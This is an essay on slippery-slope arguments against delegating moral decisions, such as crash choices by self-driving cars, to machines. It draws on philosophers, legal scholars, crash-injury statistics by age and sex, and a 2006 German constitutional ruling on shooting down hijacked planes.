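# Slippery-slope arguments against letting machines make moral decisions

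## What it means to let a machine decide who is protected

A slippery-slope argument objects to a proposal because of what it would lead to. The argument against machines that make moral decisions is roughly that once people let a machine decide whom to protect and whom to sacrifice in one kind of emergency, automated judgements of human worth will spread until machines treat people differently because of their age or sex. The usual starting point is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting one of two people. The car's program will determine which of them it hits, and critics ask where such choices would stop if a program may make this one.

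In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), the philosopher Patrick Lin gave the case a form that later writers often repeat. A car can swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, swerve right and kill an 80-year-old grandmother, or hold its course and kill both. Lin explains that some people would spare the girl because she has her whole life in front of her, she is more innocent than almost any adult, and the grandmother might well offer to die in her place. But the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers commits its more than 430,000 members to treating people fairly whatever their age, race, gender or disability, and Lin concludes that swerving either way would be wrong under this code. Holding course would be worse, because two people would die instead of one. Choosing at random would avoid prejudice but leave a life to chance when there may be reasons to decide one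 way, and Lin leaves the dilemma open.

Lin argues that the car can't always avoid the choice by braking or handing control back to the driver, as an engineer might suggest. He says a wet road or a tailgating truck can make hard braking more dangerous, and a distracted driver may need up to 40 seconds to grasp the situation when a typical accident allows one or two. He admits that the case is outlandish and that a car able to tell an eight-year-old from an 80-year-old was hypothetical when he wrote. The case's rarity matters less than it might seem, because somebody has to write the program in advance. A programmer who sets the car's priorities at a desk a year earlier is making a choice in a way that a driver swerving in a panic hardly is.

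### An older objection

The idea that some decisions should stay with people is much older than the self-driving car. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created ELIZA, a conversation program that could answer users much as a psychiatrist would. He was alarmed when colleagues asked for privacy so that they could confide in it, and when some psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), a book that Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes at length, he asked which human purposes "may not be appropriately delegated to computers". He accepted an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on a set course. He thought a computer could also be built to interview applicants at a psychiatric clinic and write up their profiles, but that this did not settle whether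 anyone should build it. He wanted to rule out substituting a computer for any human function that involves respect, understanding and love between people. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *What computers shouldn’t do*, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks he would have kept from computers.

Weizenbaum's reasons for drawing the line are less clear than where he drew it. Stephen Downes, who finds this part of the argument weak, identifies two tests in Weizenbaum's writing. A project is off limits if the very thought of it ought to disgust any civilised person, or if it has side effects that are irreversible and not entirely foreseeable. Weizenbaum's example for the second test was automatic speech recognition, which phones now perform routinely. Either that test rules out too much, or he saw a harm that people no longer notice.

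Weizenbaum objected to the computerised psychiatric interview in itself, wherever it might lead. Only the test about side effects concerns later consequences, so most of his case is not a slippery-slope argument. A person can object to the interview without fearing what comes after it, or vice versa. Lin wants carmakers to debate their choices in public, which is not a slippery-slope argument either. A University of Colorado course handout comes closer to one. It begins with a car that minimises harm, and so steers into a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. It then adds facial recognition, and asks whether truly minimising harm would require saving a famous heart surgeon, or saving the young at the expense of the old. It also asks whether the reader is comfortable with cars that score people.

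### Delegation and moral roles

Delegation, Weizenbaum's word, here means giving a machine the authority to settle a question that a person would otherwise have settled. An automated value judgement is a machine's output that ranks people's interests or claims. Either can occur without the other. The autopilot has authority over the aircraft's course but doesn't rank anyone's interests or claims. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, mention MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors. It can help a doctor weigh a patient's privacy against the duty of care, but the doctor still decides. The slippery-slope worry is about machines that both rank people's interests or claims and have the authority to decide.

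Many machines work in life-and-death settings without making moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly is in a morally charged situation because it could comfort or injure a frail resident, but its handlers train it to be safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. So is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls. It matches patterns in the caller's breathing and speech to the risk of a heart attack and shows the result to the telephone operator, who decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins were arguing against the claim that machines with moral reasoning are inevitable. They accept that machines will certainly enter hospitals and armies, as microwaves and coffee machines already have,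 but argue that machines will have a moral role only if people give them one.

If van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right, putting a computer in an emergency room is not yet a step down a slippery slope. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight researchers and commentators in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build ethical behaviour into machines. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, accept the distinction between being in a morally charged setting and having a moral role, but find the phrase "moral role" ambiguous. To them, an ethical machine is one that can make ethical decisions and act on them. They say it lacks the qualities for which people hold one another responsible, so its designers and builders are to blame for what it does. The ambiguity misled one of their co-authors,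 Adam Poulsen, who writes that the therapy dog does have a moral role, the opposite of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's point.

Fabio Fossa, in the same reply, makes the more serious objection. He argues that whether a machine gets a moral role depends on the task. If a task calls for moral agency when a person does it, automating the task also hands over the moral role, without any separate decision to do so. This is a reason to take the slope seriously, because machines could gain moral roles that nobody meant to give them. For example, a transport authority that licenses driverless taxis also approves some way of settling who bears the risk when a crash is unavoidable, even if nobody there ever discussed it.

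### How much say a person keeps

A machine can have at least four levels of control over a decision. Corti supplies information, which the operator may ignore. A program might instead recommend a decision that takes effect only with human approval, as when software drafts the refusal of a disability benefit and an official must sign it. A machine might act subject to a human veto, like a weapon that selects a target and fires unless an operator cancels within ten seconds. Or it might act alone, as Lin's car does.

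Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. When approval is required, a refusal does not take effect until an official signs it, whereas an operator who has only a veto lets the weapon fire by looking away for ten seconds. Under the definition above, advice leaves the authority where it was, and so does approval, at least on paper. But an official who signs every draft without reading it has in practice given the authority away, even though the rules have not changed.

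The Andersons recommend keeping people in the loop where, for example, the ethics is disputed. Ben Byford, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, points out that in many fields the decisions come too fast, and draw on too much data, for a person to consider them. Both points are sensible, but they conflict in the case of Lin's car, because people disagree deeply about the girl and the grandmother and there is no time to ask anyone in the car. The remaining option is for people to decide earlier, when the machine is designed. Poulsen proposes something similar for care robots, which he would let make ethical decisions only within limited situations that people have set beforehand. How reassuring this is depends on what the designers allow the machine to weigh.

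### Rules, features and proxies

A machine can get its priorities from a written rule or from learned weights, which are numbers that a program adjusts while it trains on examples. Formosa and Ryan describe a car that follows a written rule. When a crash is inevitable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, because its designers hold that maximising total happiness is right. They think engineers could probably build a simple version already, and they call its output an explicit, if crude, judgement about the value of human life. Anyone with access to the code can read the rule and see that age does not figure in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that uses learned weights, a neural network that trained on ethical dilemmas with known correct answers and was then supposed to handle new ones by itself.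 Such a network has no written rule to inspect. If the people who supplied the answers favoured the young, the network may favour them too, even though nobody wrote that preference down.

The machine may weigh personal or structural features. Personal features are traits of the individual, such as age, sex, fitness and social status. Structural features, such as the number of people in each lane, belong to the situation and stay the same if one stranger replaces another. Some features are hard to classify. A motorcyclist's helmet belongs to the individual, but it affects the program's decision only because it changes how likely the rider is to die. Lin observes that a car that aims for helmeted riders penalises people for being careful and might persuade some of them to ride without a helmet.

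A rule that tells the car to spare the younger person discriminates directly, because it treats people differently based on a protected trait. A neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts one group at a disadvantage. In Lin's example, a car designed above all to protect its own occupants should hit the lightest object available, which is the girl. This rule doesn't mention age, but it would still harm children most, and among adults it would harm women more often than men.

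A proxy is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a forbidden one. Suppose a manufacturer removes every record of age from its software but lets the cameras measure height and walking speed. A learning system can use those two measurements to tell children from adults, and many old people from young ones. A ban on using age is therefore harder to enforce than to write, especially when the weights are learned.

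### From braking to ranking

With these terms in place, the feared slide can be set out as a series of steps:

1. The car brakes for anyone in its path.
2. If it cannot stop, it damages property in preference to injuring a person.
3. If it must hit someone, it takes the course with fewer casualties.
4. It weighs the people it might hit by age.
5. It weighs them by sex or social status.
6. Machines in hospitals, welfare offices and war weigh people in the same way.

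The first step in a slippery-slope argument is whatever someone proposes now, and the feared outcome is where a critic expects it to lead. Critics start at different points on this list. Someone who accepts a car counting casualties will treat letting it consider age as the first step, while a follower of Weizenbaum might object as soon as the car compares one person's injury with another's.

A car that brakes for anyone doesn't rank people, though it may put the driver behind at some risk. It also has to classify very little of what its sensors detect, which is an advantage because classification can fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that when an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, its system had classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and decided to brake only when it was too late. Sparing people rather than property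 does involve a value judgement, though few people would dispute ranking a pedestrian above a parked car. Lin argues that any trade-off between striking one object and striking another requires somebody to set their relative weights, and that science cannot supply them.

Counting casualties is more contentious because some people lose by it. Lin imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus. If 30 people each face a one-in-three chance of death in a collision, the expected toll is ten. If the car drives off the cliff instead, one person, its owner, is certain to die. Minimising expected deaths therefore means driving off the cliff, though the owner may never have known that the car could do this. This calculation still uses only structural features. Age is a personal feature, and in 2017 a German ethics commission rejected decisions based on such features. The Moral Machine, a very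 large online survey, asked the public to choose between people who differed in traits including age and sex.

The last item on the list is a different kind of change, because a hospital could rank patients by age without borrowing anything from the car industry. The worry covers three kinds of spread: machines weigh more features of people, they do so in more fields, and people keep less say over the result. This report introduces this working division because evidence for one kind of spread is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A carmaker that adds age to its crash software has added a feature but changed nothing in medicine. A welfare office that buys a scoring program with no entry for age has brought automated judgement into a new field. If its staff then stop reading the files, people have also lost some of their say, even though the program never considered age.

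## What makes a slippery-slope argument sound or unsound

Most writers agree that a slippery-slope argument needs an acceptable-looking first step, a feared outcome, and a process that leads from one to the other. They disagree about what the process must look like. The law professor Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, takes the widest view. He counts every case in which a decision that a person might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision the person opposes. The philosopher LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, objects that this includes every argument from bad consequences. For example, someone who warns that a 90 mph speed limit would kill more drivers is simply generalising from earlier increases. LaFollette reserves the name for arguments in which the first step leads to the outcome through a series of small steps,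 each much like the one before.

Walton (2015) sets further conditions in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*. His model case is a father who warns his daughter Alice not to try heroin even once. She could stop easily at first, but the pleasure would draw her back, withdrawal symptoms would later make stopping harder, and at some point she would lose control. Walton calls the forces that push a sequence along "drivers", and the stretch where control is lost the "gray zone". Nobody can tell Alice in advance which dose will leave her unable to stop, so she is wise to refuse the first. Walton thinks that without a gray zone and a loss of control, the argument is only an ordinary warning about consequences.

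The wide definition is the most useful for somebody deciding whether to license a machine, because a bad outcome is just as bad if it arrives in one step. But the stricter one is a good reminder of how much people leave out. For example, "Let a car choose whom to hit and it will end up ranking us by sex" gives the start and end of a slope but none of the steps between them. Walton discusses a similar case from 2015, when Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. Critics called it the first step towards designer babies, and *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton finds both sides reasonable and calls the exchange a stalemate until the critics fill in the missing steps.

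### Consistency, vague boundaries and precedent

Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, distinguishes consistency arguments from causal ones. In a consistency argument, the critic claims that anyone who accepts the first step has no principled reason to reject the feared outcome. In a causal argument, the critic claims that taking the step makes the outcome more likely. In a 1992 book, Walton had instead sorted the arguments into those that rest on vague concepts, on precedent, on causes, and on a mixture of all three.

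John Keown's case against voluntary euthanasia, which Jefferson uses as an example, is a consistency argument. A doctor who ends a patient's life at the patient's request must judge that the patient would be better off dead. If that judgement justifies the killing, it would also justify killing a patient who can't express a wish. Statistics about what doctors later do won't settle whether this argument is sound. A defender of voluntary euthanasia has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and might say that the request itself helps justify the act.

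A consistency argument is sound when the reason people give for the first step also applies to the feared outcome. Even then, on LaFollette's account, it shows only that this particular reason fails to justify the step, and there may be a better one. Someone who is sure that the first step is right can also use the same argument to conclude that the outcome is acceptable. For example, Jefferson notes that some defenders of cognitive enhancement argue that because schools already improve pupils' thinking with better teaching and small classes, there is no good reason to forbid methods that act directly on the brain.

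Arguments from vague boundaries are much weaker. They have the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repeating the step one would have to call a single grain a heap. The moral version moves from an acceptable act to a terrible one through a series of differences, each too small to matter. Jefferson reports wide agreement that arguments of this form are invalid. A speed limit of 28 or 32 mph might save as many lives as one of 30, so the choice of 30 is a little arbitrary, but that is no reason to have no limit.

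Most of the steps from braking to ranking people are distinct, unlike the grains added to a heap. A car that starts to use pedestrians' ages is using a new kind of information, and an engineer can see where that happens. The boundary is blurrier for a car that estimates who would survive a collision. It might begin with helmets and go on to body size, then frailty, then age, and it would be hard to say when it had stopped predicting injuries and started ranking people. That makes it difficult to choose where to stop, but using a person's age is still different from using whether they wear a helmet.

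Precedent can make a blurred boundary more dangerous, because courts try to treat like cases alike. Walton gives the American case of Gregory Lee Johnson, who burned a flag at a demonstration. Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could punish this could also ban burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He also asked how judges could choose among these symbols without imposing their own politics. Volokh warns that "it will set a precedent" is a poor argument by itself, since a court can usually find a narrower ground for its first ruling. But later judges may find that ground arbitrary and drop it. An argument from precedent is therefore reasonable if there is some evidence that later judges will reject the narrow ground, but fallacious if it treats the first ruling as forcing the later ones.

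Real arguments usually mix these kinds. A bad consistency argument can even be part of a good causal one, because if enough people wrongly think that two cases are alike, they may move from one to the other. Jefferson describes an experiment by Adam Corner, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford that supports this. Participants used a region's number of wild animal species to judge whether it deserved Outstanding Natural Beauty status. A significant number of those who had said no changed their answer after hearing that a region with a similar number of species had received the status. The result is only suggestive, because numbers of species are much easier to compare than moral cases.

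People move most easily from one case to another when the two look alike, but a critic who sees the first step and the feared outcome as nearly alike probably objects to the first step too. Jefferson argues that an honest critic should then state that objection openly and offer the slope as a further argument.

### Testing a prediction

Causal arguments come in all strengths, so no general verdict on them is possible. Volokh breaks the decision down into how much a person likes the first step, how much they dislike the feared outcome, and how likely the step is to lead others to that outcome. One way to combine these is to reject the first step if:

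[P(outcome given the step) − P(outcome without it)] × harm > benefit of the step

P stands for probability, and harm and benefit have to be in the same units. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the benefit is 10 and the harm is 500. If the step raises the chance of the outcome from 3% to 4%, it adds an expected harm of 1% of 500, or 5, which is less than the benefit, so the step should be taken. If it raises the chance from 3% to 8%, the added expected harm is 25, and the step should not be taken. The expected harm equals the benefit when the chance rises by two percentage points.

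The subtraction is easy to forget. Someone who multiplied the whole 4% by 500 would get 20 and reject a step they should have accepted, because most of that risk existed without it. The difference can also be negative. A law that let cars count casualties but banned them from using age might make ranking by age less likely than it would be with no law.

If a harm is large enough, even a tiny rise in its probability can outweigh the benefit. If the harm were 50,000, a rise of just 0.02 percentage points would cancel the benefit, and nobody could estimate so small a rise. LaFollette discusses such apocalyptic arguments and insists on evidence of a causal link. Educating the poor could conceivably lead to a nuclear meltdown, but nobody has any reason to think it would, however terrible a meltdown would be.

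Long chains are weaker than they sound, because a chain can be less likely than not even when every step is likely. Going from a car that brakes for everyone to machines that rank people in hospitals and war takes five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That may still be more than enough for the argument to succeed. If the outcome had no chance of happening otherwise, a 33% chance of a harm of 500 would mean an expected harm of about 164, far above the benefit of 10. The steps may also not be equally likely. In the heroin case, the later ones are the most likely because Alice has lost control by then. If each step had a 95% chance, the chance of all five would be about 77%.

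### How one decision makes another more likely

The hard part of the test is estimating the rise in probability. Volokh helps by describing how one decision can bring about another. He stresses that the ways this can happen differ from case to case. For example, he considers six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. He writes about American law and politics, so the applications to machines below are illustrations, not evidence that such things have happened.

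A first step can lower the cost of the next one. Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. In his example, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each group that wants cameras think the cameras cost too much. A proposal for the full system would therefore get 42% and fail, while a proposal for plain cameras would get 56%, which he assumes is enough to pass. Once the cameras are up, their cost no longer matters, and 60% vote to add face recognition and archives. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

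For example, cars that count pedestrians could lead to cars that also weigh people by age. Counting pedestrians requires sensors and software that pick out individual people. A manufacturer that has already paid for these might cheaply add an age estimate in an update, even if the feature once looked extravagant.

Something similar can happen when people dislike seeing a rule ignored. In another of Volokh's examples, some voters would prefer to keep marijuana legal but want any ban strictly enforced. A strict ban would at first get only 50% of the vote when it needs 55%, but a lenient ban passes with 60%. Those voters then switch to supporting strict enforcement, which also passes with 60%.

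One example is the rule that a car must take the course with fewer casualties. Some owners would not want to be driven off a cliff to save strangers, and might install software that protects them. Even people who never liked the rule might be annoyed by the cheating and support sealed software with remote inspections. The car's decisions would not depend on any new facts about people, but its owner would have less control over it.

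Demands for equal treatment can also lead people to extend a compromise. Volokh considers vouchers that parents can spend at private secular schools but not at religious ones. Some voters would prefer no vouchers, but think it worse to exclude religious schools than to fund every school. Once the limited scheme exists, they vote to extend it. Similarly, if self-driving cars were allowed to favour children, some people who had opposed any ranking might find it unfair not to favour pregnant women too, and so support making sex relevant as well as age. But demands for equal treatment can also lead people to reject all ranking, because a car that ranks nobody treats people equally.

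A new law can also change people's attitudes. Few people have time to study every question, so they often treat the law as evidence of what is right. A person who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably think it dangerous because Congress banned it. Volokh expects this effect to be greater where people have no strong views of their own, trust the legal system, and think the matter is best left to experts. Much depends on which lesson people draw from the law. Some will conclude from red-light cameras that the state may photograph people who are breaking traffic laws, and others that it may record everything people do in public.

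If a regulator approved casualty counting for cars, people could likewise draw either of two lessons from it. They might learn only that fewer deaths are better when a crash is unavoidable, or they might learn more broadly that a machine may decide whose interests give way. The broader lesson would matter at the last step in the sequence, when machines move into hospitals and welfare offices, because a hospital manager who had learned it would find it easier to buy a program that ranks patients.

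Finally, people may ignore changes that seem too small to fight. Jefferson quotes an example that the philosopher Bernard Williams borrowed from Nelson Goodman. Experts accepted van Meegeren's increasingly incompetent forgeries as Vermeers because they compared each new one with a group that included the earlier forgeries. Similarly, a series of minor software updates might program a car to steer into a hedge to avoid a person, then to compare two hedges, then to compare a hedge with a cyclist and a wall with a passenger, and eventually to count casualties. This could happen only if nobody added the changes up. Volokh also concedes that a run of small changes sometimes provokes more opposition than one large change.

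### Slopes made of arguments

Cheap sensors and unnoticed updates can move people down a slippery slope without any debate. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2003) focus more on law, ethics and public policy, where people have to justify what they do. They argue that a slippery slope in these fields is a chain of arguments. Accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, and they make decisions accordingly. Rules guide these decisions, theories justify the rules, and a "research program", meaning the broad assumptions that a community shares, limits which theories its members take seriously.

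Their example is a rule that the driver who hits another car from behind must pay. Under this rule, it matters which car was behind, but not what colour the cars were or whether anyone had the radio on. One possible theory behind this choice is that the law should prevent accidents as cheaply as possible and that the driver behind has more control. Theories also determine which cases look alike. A banana resembles an orange if the question is about fruit and a cigar if it is about shape, but this doesn't make an orange resemble a cigar.

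A rule that cars should take the course with fewer casualties could likewise rest on different theories. If the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, age is already relevant and an argument for weighing people by age follows easily, whereas age is irrelevant if the aim is to count each person once. The reasons officials record when they approve the rule may therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

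This account applies better to regulators and ethics committees than to a neural network's learned weights. Nobody has argued for a preference that the network picked up in training, so a critic has no chain of arguments to break.

Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish a slippery-slope argument from the slide itself. A persuasive argument may prevent the slide it predicts by convincing people not to take the first step, so if the feared outcome never arrives, that is weak evidence that the warning was foolish.

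### Whether people could simply stop later

A common reply to slippery-slope warnings is that if people can tell two cases apart now, they will be able to tell them apart later. On this view, someone who accepts counting casualties but rejects ranking people by sex can adopt the first and still refuse the second later. Rizzo and Whitman call a version of this reply the automaton objection, because the person giving the warning seems to treat future decision-makers as automata who can't resist doing wrong.

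Volokh answers that the people who decide now are not the people who will decide later, and the two groups may want different things. In the street-camera example, the voters who wanted only plain cameras could see the line, but they were a fifth of the electorate. The soundness of a slippery-slope argument therefore depends on whether other people will draw the line in the same place.

This is a good answer when power changes hands. The engineers who write a casualty-counting program can't bind the company's next owners. The answer is less convincing when one body keeps control, knows what it wants and can reverse its decisions. A regulator that must approve every new feature can stop more easily than a voter can. People can also build a barrier when they take the first step, so that those who trust the barrier can accept the step with less fear. Volokh suggests a constitutional right that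 rules out the feared outcome, or cameras deliberately made incompatible with the technology needed for the next stage.

Thomas Douglas, whose view Jefferson discusses, argues that if future generations come to accept the feared outcome, that is some evidence that it is acceptable, so the more likely the slide, the less reason there is to fear it. Moral opinion has improved before, as when the abolition of slavery was followed by acceptance of interracial marriage. But Jefferson replies that critics more often fear that people with different values will get their way. Douglas's argument is also weak in the camera example, where face recognition is accepted because the equipment is already there, and nobody has learned anything new about whether it is right.

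### Whether these arguments only protect the status quo

LaFollette's main complaint is that people mostly use slippery-slope arguments to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. In an 1846 debate on slavery, a preacher argued against freeing black Americans because a black man might then become a governor or a judge. In 1792 Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that animals would be next. LaFollette admits that small changes sometimes lead to large ones, as these men feared, but they were wrong to think the large changes would be bad.

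LaFollette also argues that critics who have evidence that the first step leads to the predicted outcome can present it without talking about slopes, and that those who have none are playing on people's fears. Refusing a change also has consequences. A country that rejects nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may end up with very expensive energy or depend too heavily on fossil fuels. LaFollette would rather compare such risks directly, though he concedes that some slippery-slope arguments are cogent.

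The history is a reason to check whether the feared outcome is really bad, but it doesn't refute any particular argument. Rizzo and Whitman point out that civil libertarians and defenders of abortion rights use slippery-slope arguments too, and that these arguments are usually conservative only in that they oppose some change. The dilemma is partly a dispute about what to call the argument. A critic who can show that a first step lowers costs or divides voters in a certain way has the kind of evidence LaFollette wants, whatever the argument is called.

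His warning does apply to machines in one respect. Few people would want a car that ranks pedestrians by sex, but they disagree more about age, and someone who would spare Lin's eight-year-old girl may not think weighing by age is a bad outcome. If machines don't make these decisions, drivers, doctors and officials will, and they may have preferences of their own.

### What an argument about machines has to answer

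Anyone who claims that delegating moral decisions to machines is a slippery slope should be able to answer these questions:

1. What exactly is the first step, and what is the feared outcome? Would machines weigh more features of people, enter more fields, or leave people less say?
2. Is the claim that accepting the step commits people to the outcome, or that it makes the outcome more likely?
3. If it is about commitment, does the reason for the first step really cover the outcome, or would a narrower reason do?
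4. If it is about likelihood, who would take the next step, and what about the first step would make them more willing or able to take it?
5. How likely is the outcome if nobody takes the first step?
6. How bad would the outcome be, and would people who don't already oppose the first step agree?
7. What would people lose by refusing the first step?
8. Could they take it and block the outcome at the same time, and who would have the power to remove the block later?

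## Whether counting lives leads to weighing them by age or sex

People who accept a car that counts casualties may have committed themselves to a car that chooses by age and sex. The consistency argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a machine can't avoid all harm, it may choose the act with the least expected harm.
2. Expected harm depends on people's age and sex.
3. Nothing principled separates counting lives from weighing them.
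4. So a machine may choose whom to hit by age and sex.

The word "weighing" in the third premise is ambiguous. A car might use a person's age to predict whether an impact would kill them, or to decide how much their death would matter.

### Two ways to minimise harm

Suppose a car must hit either a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live or an 80-year-old with 9. The impact would have a 10% chance of killing the 30-year-old and a 30% chance of killing the 80-year-old, who is frailer. All these figures are invented.

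A car that minimises expected deaths hits the younger person, whose risk of dying if hit is 0.10, rather than the older person, whose risk is 0.30. A car that minimises expected years of life lost hits the older person, because the expected loss is 0.30 × 9 = 2.7 years, compared with 0.10 × 50 = 5.0 years for the younger person. A car that ignores age assigns both people the same average risk, so it needs a coin toss or some other way to break the tie.

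Suppose a car must hit either a man with a 10% risk of death if hit or a woman of the same age with a 13% risk. A car that minimises deaths will always hit the man. If both have 50 years left, a car that minimises lost years will do the same, because hitting him costs an expected 5.0 years of life and hitting her costs 6.5. The benefit of knowing their sex is small, though. Choosing at random would cause 0.115 expected deaths per crash and always hitting the man would cause 0.10, so always hitting the man would save about one life in every 67 such crashes.

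A car that uses age only to minimise deaths sacrifices the young, so these results don't fit the usual fear that a machine that starts by counting lives will end by sacrificing the old. The car would sacrifice the old only if somebody also decided to count years of life lost instead of deaths, and counting lives doesn't require that decision.

### How much age and sex change the risk

Older pedestrians are much more likely to be seriously injured or killed when a vehicle hits them. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analyses 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. Each extra year of age raised the odds of a serious or fatal injury (the probability of such an injury divided by the probability of avoiding one) by about 3%. For a vehicle of average height travelling at 40 km/h, the paper's formula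 gives a risk of about 25% for a 30-year-old and 59% for an 80-year-old. Being 50 years older adds about as much risk as an extra 16 km/h of vehicle speed.

Monfort and Mueller found no significant difference between men and women, but their sample was too small to rule out a difference. Men's odds of serious or fatal injury could have been anywhere from about a third of women's to more than twice as high. The study therefore gives a programmer some reason to treat older pedestrians as more fragile, but not to treat women differently from men.

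Researchers have much more data on people inside vehicles, which would matter if a car had to choose between hitting two other cars. The newest large study is *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) built 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 injury outcomes and six crash types. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. In crashes other than rollovers, women's odds of at least a moderate injury were 1.39 times men's.

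Women's odds of death were 0.89 times men's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Age mattered far more, as people aged 65 and over had 7.72 times the odds of death of those aged 13 to 24. These figures are estimates, because about 68% of the occupants lacked at least one relevant piece of data and the researchers had to fill the gaps statistically.

Studies of fatal crashes have produced different results on sex. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, compared men's and women's risks using another occupant of the same car as a benchmark. In passenger cars, 25-year-old women were about 20% more likely to die than men of that age in crashes from 1975 to 2020, and about 12% more likely from 2010 to 2020. When Craig and colleagues looked only at cars with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died, women's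 odds of death rose to 1.12 times men's, though this was not significant either. The direction of the difference thus depends partly on which crashes researchers include.

Women's extra risk of death also varies with age. DiSabatino (2022) reports that in an earlier NHTSA study it was greatest among the young, while female drivers of 65 and over had a lower risk than male drivers. The gap is also shrinking. According to NHTSA, it fell from 18% in older vehicles to 6.3% in those from 2010 to 2020, and to 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020. A fixed penalty or bonus based on sex in a car's software would probably soon be wrong.

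Sex is partly a proxy for what people drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* that more than 20% of the men in its study crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. The institute's *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes* looked only at belted SUV drivers in head-on collisions. The women were 17% more likely than the men to suffer serious or fatal injuries. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, they were only 11% more likely, and that difference was not statistically significant. A car choosing between two vehicles could use their size and speed, which are easier to detect than the driver's sex.

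The second premise is therefore well supported for age but only weakly supported for sex. It also assumes that harm means injuries, deaths or lost years. If a car minimises the number of people it hits, age and sex don't affect the result.

### Whether the numbers should count at all

The philosopher John Taurek would reject the first premise. In *Should the numbers count?* (1977), he pointed out that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. Likewise, he thought, when five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) explains that Taurek would toss a coin between saving one stranger and saving a larger group if equal concern for each person were his only motive. Taurek still thought it would be wrong to save nobody, or to let an extra person die when saving them would require no sacrifice.

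Taurek's reason is directly relevant to the third premise. He thought that giving priority to the larger group was like saving people in order of IQ or social importance, because neither policy shows equal concern for everyone's survival. He in effect reversed the consistency argument, reasoning that since ranking people is wrong and counting them is no better, counting them is wrong too.

Derek Parfit drew the opposite conclusion from equality. "Each counts for one," he wrote in his reply to Taurek. "That is why more count for more." Muñoz argues that neither of them can win the dispute by appealing to equality, and uses voting rules to show why. Majority rule is anonymous, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences. But a rule that gives every voter a veto is anonymous too, and it resembles Taurek's view because no group can outvote a single opponent. Under majority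 rule, one voter who changes sides can also break a tie. Muñoz thinks this is a further ideal that Taurek can reject without treating anyone as less than equal.

Anonymity is one principled difference between counting and weighing. A car that counts people behaves the same way if any two strangers swap places, whereas a car that gives a woman's death more weight than a man's does not. But anonymity only rules out using age or sex as a measure of worth. A car that minimises expected deaths protects the 80-year-old because of her 30% risk, and it would protect a 30-year-old with the same risk just as much. Muñoz mostly considers cases where everyone has the same at stake, so his argument doesn't settle what to do when people's risks differ.

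A coin toss can also be reasonable for someone who thinks numbers matter. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of choosing between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, where the fairness of a coin toss may outweigh the value of saving one more life. The choice between the man and the woman is also a plausible case for a coin toss, since their risks are 10% and 13%. A choice between one pedestrian and five is not, because if every impact were fatal, a coin toss would kill three people on average, while a car that counted would kill one. Most people who accept the first premise will probably accept it for this sort of case.

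### Killing some people to save others

German law is stricter about sacrificing people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after a man in a small plane threatened to crash into a Frankfurt skyscraper in 2003, Germany passed the Aviation Security Act. It allowed the defence minister, as a last resort, to order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court declared this provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would treat them as mere objects, because the state would be killing them as a means of saving others.

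The court considered several objections to this conclusion. One was that people who board a plane consent to being shot down if hijackers take it over, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers were doomed anyway. The judges answered that people on the ground could rarely be sure of this, and that in any case the constitution protects each life equally, however long it has left. They did not think shooting down a plane that carried only attackers would violate human dignity, since attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up.

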